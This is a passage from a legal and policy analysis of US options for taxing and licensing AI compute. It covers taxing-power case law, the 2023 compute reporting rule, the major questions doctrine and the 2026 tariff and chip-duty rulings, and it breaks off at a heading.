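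Jones also held that the Necessary and Proper Clause did not authorize the ban. She reasoned that if Congress could forbid an activity because someone might hide taxable income from it, Congress could also make remote work a crime. She did not object to licensing distillers or to rules on making, bottling and labeling spirits, because those rules help the government collect the tax while allowing production. Without the ban, home distillers would face the same licensing rules and penalties as commercial ones.

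She drew the line using two Supreme Court cases. *United States v. Dewitt* (1869) concerned a federal ban on selling a certain lamp oil. The government argued that the ban would increase sales of other oils, which Congress taxed, but the Court found that connection too remote. In *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), the Court upheld a rule that packages of taxed tobacco contain nothing but tobacco. The rule made the taxed product easier to measure, and anyone could still sell tobacco.

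Eleven days after the Fifth Circuit's decision, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Ream v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2026). The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home distilling ban* explains that the Sixth Circuit also found that the taxing power alone could not support the home-distilling ban, because that power only lets Congress make people pay. But the court upheld the ban under the Necessary and Proper Clause. Judge Raymond Kethledge relied on the long history of evasion and called his judgment "factbound", so the decision does not give Congress a general power to ban whatever is hard to tax.

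In its petition, the Department of Justice argues that the Fifth Circuit counted only the revenue lost when people give up distilling. It says others would move to licensed premises, where inspectors can make sure they pay. The revenue gained from them could outweigh the loss. If 100 home distillers each owe $10 and seven-eighths of the total goes unpaid, the Treasury collects $125. If a ban makes 80 of them quit and the other 20 move to licensed premises and pay in full, it collects $200. The department adds that even a registration rule loses some revenue, since a few people will stop distilling rather than register.

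Those are fair criticisms of the claim that a ban can only reduce revenue. But they don't apply to Jones's other point, that a distiller willing to register can keep distilling and pay the tax, while one who wants to distill at home has no lawful way to do it.

On October 19 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the home-distilling case (ABC News, *Supreme Court agrees to review Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*, 2026). The government has asked the justices only whether the ban is a necessary and proper way to carry out the taxing power. Until the Court rules, a chip company that objects to a requirement attached to a tax would do well to sue in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's decision binds trial judges.

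### Four duties that Congress might add to the chip tax

The outcome of both cases depended on whether a rule helps the government collect a tax. *Silencer Shop* requires a tax that raises money and a real connection between that tax and the duty the rule imposes. *McNutt* adds that the rule must normally leave people free to do the taxed activity if they pay the tax. The Sixth Circuit would relax that requirement where Congress has good evidence of evasion.

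Four possible additions to the model tax would have very different chances of surviving a legal challenge if they rested on the taxing power alone. A requirement to register serial numbers is the safest, followed by quarterly reports of each chip's location, then a duty to disclose training runs. A ban on selling to unapproved buyers is the least likely to survive.

Serial numbers let an auditor check whether the tax on a particular chip has been paid. Suppose an auditor counts 10,400 accelerators in a data center, but the records show tax payments for only 10,000. At a tax of $7,500 per chip, the other 400 could account for $3 million in unpaid tax. A serial-number registry doesn't stop anyone from buying a chip, and it resembles the record-keeping that courts have long accepted for liquor and tobacco.

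Congress should still limit how long the duty to register lasts. The 1971 gun decision relied on the government collecting $200 again at the next transfer, while the model tax applies only to the first U.S. sale or import. Making later owners re-register a used accelerator would bring in no new tax, so the government would have to argue that it needs those records to find chips that escaped the tax.

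Location reports are a closer call, because moving a taxed chip from Ohio to Nevada does not change what anyone owes. The government could say regular reports would help auditors find untaxed chips, much as ATF said transfer applications exposed unregistered dealers. Suppose owners report on a million chips four times a year, and 0.03 percent of the four million entries each reveal a different untaxed chip. The reports would then uncover 1,200 untaxed chips and $9 million in tax. Hendrix would probably focus on how small that percentage is, but a judge who followed the Sixth Circuit might accept the reports as a reasonable rule for handling taxed goods.

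Exported chips are different because the tax has to exempt them. A seller who falsely claims that a chip is going abroad avoids $7,500, so the government can reasonably ask for proof of export. One shipping record would be enough, so the exemption would not justify quarterly reports from every data center. If Congress instead taxed the use of accelerators by the hour, regular reports of use would be little more than tax returns.

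The duty to disclose training runs has almost no connection to the model tax, which is the same whether a chip trains a frontier model or renders a film. The duty would also reach people who owe no tax, such as a developer that rents accelerators from a cloud company, because the tax is paid when the cloud company buys them.

Congress could connect a duty to disclose training runs to the tax by making the rate depend on how a chip is used. Suppose it charged 10 percent on most accelerators and 25 percent on those used in a training run above 10^26 operations. The difference on a $30,000 chip would be $4,500, and the government would need to know about the run to collect the extra money. But the closer the higher rate came to punishing unapproved training, the more it would look like a penalty rather than a tax, and a court that struck down the higher rate might well strike down the disclosure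 duty too.

A ban on sales to unapproved buyers has the same problem as the ban on home distilling. If an agency blocked an order for 10,000 accelerators, the Treasury would lose $75 million in tax, and the buyer could not get the chips by offering to pay it. Even the Sixth Circuit's approach would do little to support the ban at first, because Congress had struggled to collect the whiskey tax for decades before it restricted where people could distill, while a new chip tax would have no history of evasion. The purchase of a large cluster is also much harder to hide than a still in a cellar.

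The ranking of these last two duties is debatable, because older cases give the government some support for controlling sales. Courts upheld the firearms registration system, including its approval requirement, while the $200 tax was in force. In *United States v. Doremus* (1919), the Supreme Court also let Congress require official order forms for sales of taxed narcotics. These precedents would help most with a narrow rule, such as one that stops a seller from delivering chips until the tax agency confirms payment. They would help much less if the agency blocked sales because it considered the buyers' AI projects dangerous, since that has nothing to do with whether they will pay.

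Exemptions could create legal problems even for the safest duty. If Congress exempted accelerators bought by universities, a university could argue, as the silencer owners did, that registration would not help collect any tax. The government would answer that it needs the records to stop other buyers from falsely claiming the exemption. That is a stronger argument than it had in *Silencer Shop*, where Congress had removed the tax for everyone.

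### If Congress relied on the commerce power

Supporters of these duties can reply that Congress can regulate the chip market directly under its power over interstate commerce. The government argued similarly in *Silencer Shop* that the firearms rules mostly cover people and goods in an interstate market, so the commerce power could support them even without a tax.

Hendrix rejected the argument because he thought Congress had never used that power for these rules. The sections at issue are in the tax code, refer repeatedly to taxes and do not mention interstate commerce. Two other sections of the same act do mention interstate transport or imports, so he inferred that Congress had left such language out of the rest on purpose. He also compared the act with the Federal Firearms Act of 1938, in which Congress expressly regulated guns moving in interstate commerce.

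This is the most disputable part of Hendrix's opinion, and another judge could easily disagree with him. In 1948 the Supreme Court said that a law's validity "does not depend on recitals of the power" behind it. Congress's findings in the Affordable Care Act relied on interstate commerce, yet the Court upheld the insurance payment as a tax. A Fifth Circuit panel also wrote in 1994 that the commerce power could support the National Firearms Act, but Hendrix dismissed that statement as an aside that later Supreme Court decisions had overtaken.

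Congress can avoid the dispute by explicitly basing the duties on its commerce power. Hendrix did not hold that Congress lacked the power to require registration, and he wrote that any repair "must come from Congress". A chip law could put the four duties in a separate part of the bill, outside the tax code, with findings about the national and international market for accelerators. Each duty should apply only to chips that have crossed a state or national border, or to businesses that operate across state lines. Most advanced chips come from abroad, so that limit would exclude very little. The commerce language should cover every duty, because a reference to commerce in only one section could lead a judge to infer that the others rest on the tax.

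With that foundation, the government would no longer need to show that a duty helps collect revenue. Even the ban on sales to unapproved buyers would be an ordinary regulation of a commercial market. The duties could still face other constitutional objections, such as a free-speech claim against forced disclosure of training runs.

The home-distilling case is unlikely to block this route. The trial judge ruled that the ban exceeded the commerce power, and the government did not contest that point on appeal. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, considers the decision less significant because it does not address the commerce question. Buying $300 million worth of accelerators is also much more closely tied to interstate commerce than making bourbon at home for friends.

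The commerce power would also protect duties such as serial-number registration if a later Congress cut the chip tax to zero in a budget bill, as Congress did with the silencer tax in 2025. A registry that rested only on the tax would then lose its constitutional basis.

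## The 10^26 reporting rule of 2023: regulating compute under an old statute

From 2023 until January 2025, the Biden administration required AI developers to disclose large training runs, something Congress has never required. It relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. The requirement was the first federal use of a compute threshold and is the closest thing to a precedent for the model license. Critics called it illegal even though the government asked only for information. A license based on the same act would have been much harder to defend.

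### What developers had to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. A company can't easily tell in advance whether a model will fit that description, so the order also set a temporary numerical test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

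Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that triggered a report.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on large training runs they had done or planned to do in the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

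President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged the order in court by then, so no judge decided whether the DPA allowed it.

### Was the reporting rule legal?

Critics attacked the order in Congress. According to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds objected that AI was not a national emergency. At a House hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), Representative Nancy Mace called the use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly illegal". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the committee that the government would be watching a whole industry for risks that had nothing to do with production. Representative Gerry Connolly replied that Congress was doing nothing about AI, so the president had to act. Congress's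 failure to pass a law doesn't give a president legal authority, though Connolly's argument may be a good political defense.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the most detailed case against the order. She argues that the DPA exists to secure supplies for national defense, through priority contracts, loans and stockpiles. Presidents have used it to expand mining, build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the pandemic. In her view, the AI order instead dealt with threats that had not yet appeared, or with problems not directly connected to national security, such as discrimination and job losses.

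The government relied instead on the DPA's information clause. The clause lets the president demand reports from anyone as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI, so it needed to know how many companies could build the most advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

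The government had a better case than its critics allowed. The DPA applies in peacetime, as Mehra's own quotation from it shows, so Rounds's point about an emergency is weak. The information clause is not limited to physical goods, and the order's reporting section does not mention discrimination or jobs. The most vulnerable part of the government's case was the range of questions BIS could ask. The proposed rule covered any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and a company could reasonably have argued that this went well beyond a study of industrial capacity.

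A power to collect information does not include a power to forbid training. LawAI points out that the order used Title VII of the DPA, which contains the information clause, rather than Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, Title I might support licensing by letting the government make cloud companies put vetted customers first or turn others away. But Congress wrote those powers to secure resources for defense, not to keep people from using them.

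Officials still consider using Title I. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Forcing a company to supply a product is much closer to the act's original purpose than stopping it from making one.

Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency currently has authority to license AI development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the 2023 order asked to write safety guidelines, can publish standards but cannot enforce them. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can control the training of a general-purpose model. An agency that tried to license training would face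 a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

### When an agency needs clear permission

The leading case on this doctrine is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit a power plant's emissions to what the "best system of emission reduction" can achieve. For decades the agency had chosen systems that made each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it adopted the Clean Power Plan, which treated a nationwide move away from coal as the best system. The EPA expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030. No equipment could bring a coal plant within the new limits, so its owner would have to generate less power or pay for cleaner power elsewhere.

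The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. Six years later, the Court ruled that the EPA had lacked the authority to adopt it.

A judge applying the doctrine first decides whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power. In *West Virginia*, Chief Justice Roberts pointed to several signs that the EPA was doing so. The agency had found a major new power in an old, rarely used provision, and that power would let it restructure the energy market. Congress had repeatedly rejected similar programs, and the EPA had admitted that it needed expertise it did not traditionally use. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch listed triggers from earlier cases: great political significance, regulating a significant part of the economy or requiring billions of dollars in private spending, and intruding into an area that normally belongs to the states.

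If the power is extraordinary, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization" for it. A plausible reading of the statute is no longer enough. The EPA could fairly describe a shift from coal to gas as a "system", but Roberts replied that almost anything could be a system. Gorsuch suggested four things for judges to examine:

- whether the agency relies on direct language or on a vague or minor provision
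- whether Congress wrote the statute to address the problem at hand
- whether the agency has read the statute this way before
- whether the decision fits the agency's mission and expertise

The 2023 reporting rule might have escaped the major questions doctrine because complying with it would have cost so little. If paperwork cost $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours required each year would have cost the whole industry $1 million. A challenger could still have argued that the doctrine applied, citing the political fight over AI and the bills Congress had failed to pass.

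A license under the DPA would be much easier to challenge. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that it would raise a major question, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The government would then do badly on most of Gorsuch's four points. The DPA does not mention approving AI training, Congress wrote it to deal with shortages, and presidents have not used it to license research. Expertise is the government's best point, since BIS already controls exports of advanced chips, but it would not make up for the lack of clear language in the statute.

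### What agencies lost in Loper Bright

Most disputes over an agency's powers are too small to raise a major question. For about forty years, *Chevron* deference gave agencies an advantage in those disputes by requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that deference changed the result only when the judge would otherwise have read the statute differently.

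*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a good example. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would choose the better of the two definitions itself.

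The Supreme Court made that change in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law". An agency can still try to persuade judges, and its view carries more weight if it reasoned carefully, adopted the view soon after Congress passed the statute, and has kept to it since. Judges continue to defer to agencies on facts and policy choices.

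The most important exception for AI licensing is express delegation, in which Congress explicitly authorizes an agency to define a term. The Court's examples include a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes. A judge would still check that the commission stayed within its authority and explained its choice, but would not substitute a different definition.

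In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan named AI as a field in which courts would now play "a commanding role". According to LawAI's paper, she probably overstated the problem. If Congress copied the wording of the 2023 order into a statute and told the Commerce Department to define the covered models, *Loper Bright* would probably not affect the department's power to do so.

### Changing the threshold under three kinds of statute

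Suppose Congress enacts the model license and the agency starts by requiring approval for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two years later, better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with much less computation. The agency could lower the threshold to 10^25, or it could drop the threshold and require approval for any model likely to have certain dangerous abilities. Whether either change would survive a legal challenge would depend on the wording of the statute.

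| What the statute provides | Threshold lowered to 10^25 | Capability test instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a "frontier model", which it leaves undefined | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| Approval for runs above 10^26 operations | Fails | Fails |
| The same, with power to update the number | Probably survives | Fails |
| Power to define and update the "technical conditions" | Probably survives | Uncertain |

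**The statute neither defines "frontier model" nor expressly authorizes the agency to define it.** A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations sues. The agency argues that its power to approve frontier models implies a power to define them. Under *Chevron*, a judge would have had to assume that it did if the term was ambiguous. Now the judge may find no such power and decide what the term means.

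A frontier model ordinarily means one among the most advanced, which helps the developer. LawAI's paper reports that the most capable models when it was written had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from that level for five years, they would reach about 5 × 10^28, or 5,000 times the agency's new threshold. Even if the agency showed that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations was now as dangerous as an older frontier model, that would not put it at the frontier today. The agency's earlier choice of 10^26 would also make its new reading less persuasive.

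A capability test fits the word "frontier" better, but developers generally cannot measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, and the license applies before training begins. The agency would therefore have to rely on predictions. Even a judge who accepted the definition might find those predictions too unreliable, or might decide that such a broad licensing power needed clearer support from Congress.

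Because the statute sets the threshold at 10^26, the agency cannot lower it to 10^25. That change would have failed even under *Chevron*, because the number is not ambiguous. The agency also cannot substitute a capability test, since that would exempt some training runs that Congress chose to cover and add others that Congress left out. It could still consider a model's likely abilities when deciding whether to approve a run above the threshold.

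There could still be a dispute over how to count operations. AI chips constantly multiply two numbers and add a third, and the proposed rule of 2024 counted each such step as two operations, following industry practice. Under that method, a run with 6 × 10^25 of these steps contains 1.2 × 10^26 operations and needs a license, but it wouldn't need one if each step counted as one operation. The proposed rule also counted fine-tuning as training. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether "operations" and "training" in the statute carry those meanings, unless Congress had expressly left the definitions to the agency.

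If Congress lets the agency change the threshold, lowering it to 10^25 is the kind of decision Congress assigned to it. A developer challenging the change would have to show that the agency skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a rule is arbitrary if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. The agency would struggle to justify 10^25 if its own tests showed that models became dangerous only at 3 × 10^25.

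Congress could make the update safer by including a criterion for choosing the number. In *West Virginia*, the Court contrasted limits that follow an objective criterion with limits that an agency sets "wherever the Agency sees fit". One possible criterion is in an early draft of California's SB 1047, which covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. LawAI warns in its paper that a statute like this should also say who works out the equivalent number each year. Otherwise, a developer could challenge every update.

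The power to change the compute threshold does not include the power to replace it with a capability test. The 2023 order's phrase "technical conditions" is broader and could arguably include test scores. LawAI's paper describes a hypothetical in which BIS relies on that phrase ten years later to license a new kind of AI that needs little computation. A skeptical judge could hold that Congress had not clearly authorized such an expansion. Congress can avoid this argument by stating in the statute that the agency may use operation counts, capability tests or both.

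The model tax needs less updating, because a 25 percent charge rises and falls with the chip's price. But someone still has to decide what counts as an accelerator, and a company selling expensive graphics chips for video games could bring much the same case as the motor manufacturers did. Hardware definitions also become outdated. In the 1990s the government controlled supercomputer exports by speed and had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A tax statute should therefore expressly let the Treasury define and update the term "accelerator".

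### Slow rules and late challenges

An agency with clear authority may still take too long to use it. Mark and Scher point out that an important rule needs more than the usual round of public comment, which can last 180 days if the rule is complex. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period and the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, these steps could take 270 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would be almost three times as big by then.

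The agency may also need approval from the White House budget office for its questions to developers, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires it for most requests that put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. In 2024, BIS planned to avoid most of this delay by using an approval it already had for surveys of defense industries. A new licensing agency might not have an existing approval to use.

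The history of the 2023 order partly supports their worry. BIS took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule and never finished it. But it sent out its first survey within the 90-day deadline, partly because the order had supplied a temporary threshold. A licensing statute could likewise set 10^26 as the default until the agency chooses another number.

Agencies can sometimes skip public comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. A federal appeals court accepted this justification in 2004 for a rule that let the government quickly revoke the licenses of pilots it considered security risks. But courts interpret the exception narrowly, and a trial judge ruled that the government had misused it to require masks on public transportation during the pandemic. An AI agency that invoked good cause for every update would run a considerable risk of losing in court.

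Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the public comment, OIRA and paperwork requirements. That would save months, but it could make the rules easier to challenge in court as arbitrary. Public comments alert an agency to mistakes and give it a chance to answer objections before a judge hears them. A safer compromise would be to keep a short comment period and set a firm deadline for the final rule.

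Even if the threshold survived an early lawsuit, it could still be challenged later. The usual deadline for challenging a federal rule is six years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the six years begin when the rule injures the person suing, not when the agency issues it. The case concerned a Federal Reserve rule from 2011, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Six-Year Limitations Period For Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024). JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the company that sued opened seven years after the rule was issued, so under the old view its deadline would have passed before it opened.

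This matters more for AI than for many industries because new developers keep appearing. If an agency issued its threshold in 2027 and a company founded in 2034 first needed a license in 2035, the company could challenge the original rule until 2041, even if every older developer had accepted it. It could also choose a court that had not yet considered the question.

Congress can close this gap by setting a shorter deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* notes that some challenges under the Clean Water Act must begin within 120 days of the agency's final action. A licensing statute could use the same limit, so the agency would know within months whether anyone had challenged its threshold.

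### What a clear statute can fix

Supporters of licensing can answer most of these objections by pointing out that the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* restrict what agencies can do with their existing powers but do not stop Congress from giving them more. In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court left major decisions to Congress or to an agency with a clear delegation. Mark and Scher add that Congress need not describe every policy in advance, as long as the statute makes clear that the agency has authority over that kind of decision.

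The reply is right about the basic license. If Congress writes that nobody may begin a training run above 10^26 operations without approval from a named agency, a developer can't plausibly argue that the agency invented the requirement. The same is true of the model tax if Congress sets the rate and says what it applies to.

The remaining risk comes mostly from later decisions. A developer could still claim that the agency arbitrarily refused its application or changed the threshold without good evidence. A new technology could also fall outside the statute's wording. Broader wording would help, but very broad wording could prompt a claim that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power.

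It's also hard to predict how clearly Congress must authorize a rule for it to survive. The Cato Institute's essay on the 2022 case, also called *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticizes Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance, and the justices were still divided over the doctrine in 2026. Congress can limit the damage from a court loss by keeping 10^26 in the statute as a fallback. If a judge struck down a lower threshold or a capability test, the agency could keep licensing the largest training runs while it wrote a better rule.

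## The president's tariffs and the 25 percent AI chip duty: levies without a new act of Congress

A president may try to charge AI companies for their chips without waiting for Congress to pass a tax. Donald Trump has already used older laws to charge importers this way. In 2025 he put tariffs on goods from almost every country under an emergency statute, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the statute did not give him the power to impose tariffs. In January 2026 he used a different statute to put a 25 percent duty on certain AI accelerators. That duty has the same rate as the model tax, but most of the chips that American developers use are exempt.

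### Why a power to regulate is not a power to tax

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and the rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent.

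Seven small businesses and twelve states sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the president in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so the case depended on what Congress meant by those two words.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, first noted that IEEPA lists nine things the president may do, such as blocking or prohibiting a transaction, but mentions neither tariffs nor duties. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs in other laws, it has said so, and it has usually capped the rate, limited how long the tariff lasts, or required an investigation first.

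He then turned to the word "regulate", which ordinarily means to control something by rules. Many statutes let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one where this included a power to tax. It admitted that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. The same phrase in IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. If "regulate" included taxing, Congress would have given the president a power it did not have itself.

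Justice Elena Kagan calculated that the nine verbs, applied to eleven kinds of transaction, make 99 possible powers, and that none except the one at issue would raise money.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought it made little sense to let a president ban a product but not charge a duty on it. Precedent also supported him. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and his lawyers defended it under an earlier law that contained the same words. An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975, and Congress reused the words in IEEPA two years later. The majority replied that one narrow decision by a specialized appeals court had not settled what the words meant. It also rejected the idea that a tariff is just a milder form of ban, because a tariff raises revenue and is therefore a different kind of power.

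That point matters for the model license. Suppose Congress told an agency to "regulate" training runs above 10^26 operations and let it refuse approval. The agency might offer to approve the next run on a $300 million cluster for $75 million, reasoning that a developer is better off paying than being refused. After *Learning Resources*, that argument would probably fail. If Congress wants the agency to charge for licenses, it should explicitly authorize the charge and say how large it can be.

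The model tax does not have this problem, because Congress itself would impose it. The decision helps the tax's defenders a little by confirming that a charge on imports falls under the taxing power.

### What the split means for the major questions doctrine

All six justices in the majority agreed on the ordinary meaning of "regulate". Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. They thought the doctrine applied especially strongly to taxation. They also pointed to the size of the tariffs, which the government said would reduce the federal deficit by $4 trillion. The student loan program that the Court struck down under the doctrine in 2023 would have canceled $430 billion in debt.

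Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join that part of the opinion. Kagan had objected to the doctrine in earlier cases and considered it unnecessary in this one. Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito had accepted the doctrine before, but they would not apply it to foreign affairs and thought Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough anyway.

Only three justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, were willing to use the doctrine against a tariff. Kavanaugh doubted that their reasoning would bind later courts and asked whether it was "a ticket good for one day and one train only". The doctrine could still defeat an agency that tried to license American training runs under an old statute. The agency would be regulating American companies at home, which Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs would not obviously cover, and he, Thomas and Alito could join the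 other three to make six votes against it.

The government would therefore have a strong reason to present a license as a matter of national security or foreign policy. If Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito agreed, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson still rejected the major questions doctrine, six justices would judge the license by ordinary statutory interpretation. The license might still fail, since the tariffs also lost under that approach.

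The three justices who applied the doctrine also disagree about how demanding it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before the executive can use an extraordinary power. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context, and she wrote that less obvious clues can sometimes be enough. An agency with unusually strong historical support for its reading of a statute might persuade Barrett but not Gorsuch.

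These differences matter much less for a chip levy. Six justices have already rejected arguments like the claim that a president's power to "regulate" or "control" chips includes a power to tax them, and they did not need the doctrine to do so.

### Refunding $166 billion

The Court did not say what should happen to the money. Kavanaugh repeated a prediction from the oral argument that refunds would be a "mess". Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the total at $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers.

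In March 2026 Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs cases, ruled that every importer that had paid was entitled to a refund, and the next month he ordered refunds for all of them. Government lawyers argued that he could not order payments to companies that had never sued, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). The government has still returned most of the money. A court filing put refunds at about $100 billion in early August, according to Reuters' *US refunds $100 billion in tariffs struck down by Supreme Court* (2026), and Rogelberg cites Treasury figures of more than $115 billion as of that month.

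Thousands of importers are still waiting for refunds, many of them small businesses that made mistakes in their claims or cannot afford a lawyer. In October the court let a class action go forward on behalf of all of them. Their lawyers have asked for automatic refunds, and the government has until December 9 to respond.

Trump ordered the main tariffs in February and April 2025. Three courts ruled against them that year, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until February 2026. An unlawful chip duty could likewise stay in force long enough to affect a full year of purchases.

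Refunds would not fully undo that effect. The money goes to the importer of record, the company named on the customs paperwork. If a server manufacturer imported the accelerators and passed the cost on, the AI developer that bought the servers would have no automatic claim to the refund and would have to rely on the manufacturer to share it.

The case also affects where a challenger can sue. The Supreme Court threw out the lawsuit that two of the companies had won in Washington, because only the Court of International Trade can hear claims arising from tariff laws. Challenges to the part of the model tax collected at the border could have to go there too, while a dispute over a domestic sale would go through the ordinary tax refund process. Congress could avoid an early fight over jurisdiction by naming the court in the statute.

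### The chip duty of January 2026

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product after the Commerce Department investigates and finds that those imports threaten national security. Commerce sent Trump its report on semiconductors on December 22, 2025. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, says the report met the 270-day deadline. It adds that the government had not yet released the report, although the statute requires it to publish a version.

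Trump issued Proclamation 11002 on January 14, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The stated problem is dependence on foreign suppliers. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

The duty took effect the next day. It is 25 percent of a product's value and applies only to chips, or products containing chips, that fall within one of two performance windows.

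| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Lower window | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 |
| Upper window | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 |

Customs officials calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000. If its memory bandwidth is 4,800, it falls in the lower window and is subject to the duty. A chip that performs 3,000 trillion such operations per second scores 24,000, which is too high for the duty to apply.

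The windows cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. They don't cover Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips, so the duty was probably not meant to slow frontier AI.

Even an H200 often owes nothing. The duty does not apply to chips for:

- data centers in the United States
- repairs and replacements
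- research and development
- startups
- consumer products such as gaming computers
- factory robots and other civil industrial uses
- government agencies and other public bodies

The Secretary of Commerce can also exempt any other use that he thinks strengthens the American technology supply chain.

The data center exemption is the most reliable one, but only the largest AI projects qualify, because it covers only a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A new facility for the cluster of 20,000 H100 accelerators described earlier would not qualify, since that cluster draws a little over 25 megawatts. An established company building a cluster of that size with H200s would have to find another exemption or pay the duty.

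Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. Hsiao credits the data center exemption, but the narrow windows must have helped too, since many units would have fallen outside them whatever their use.

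### Plans for a wider duty

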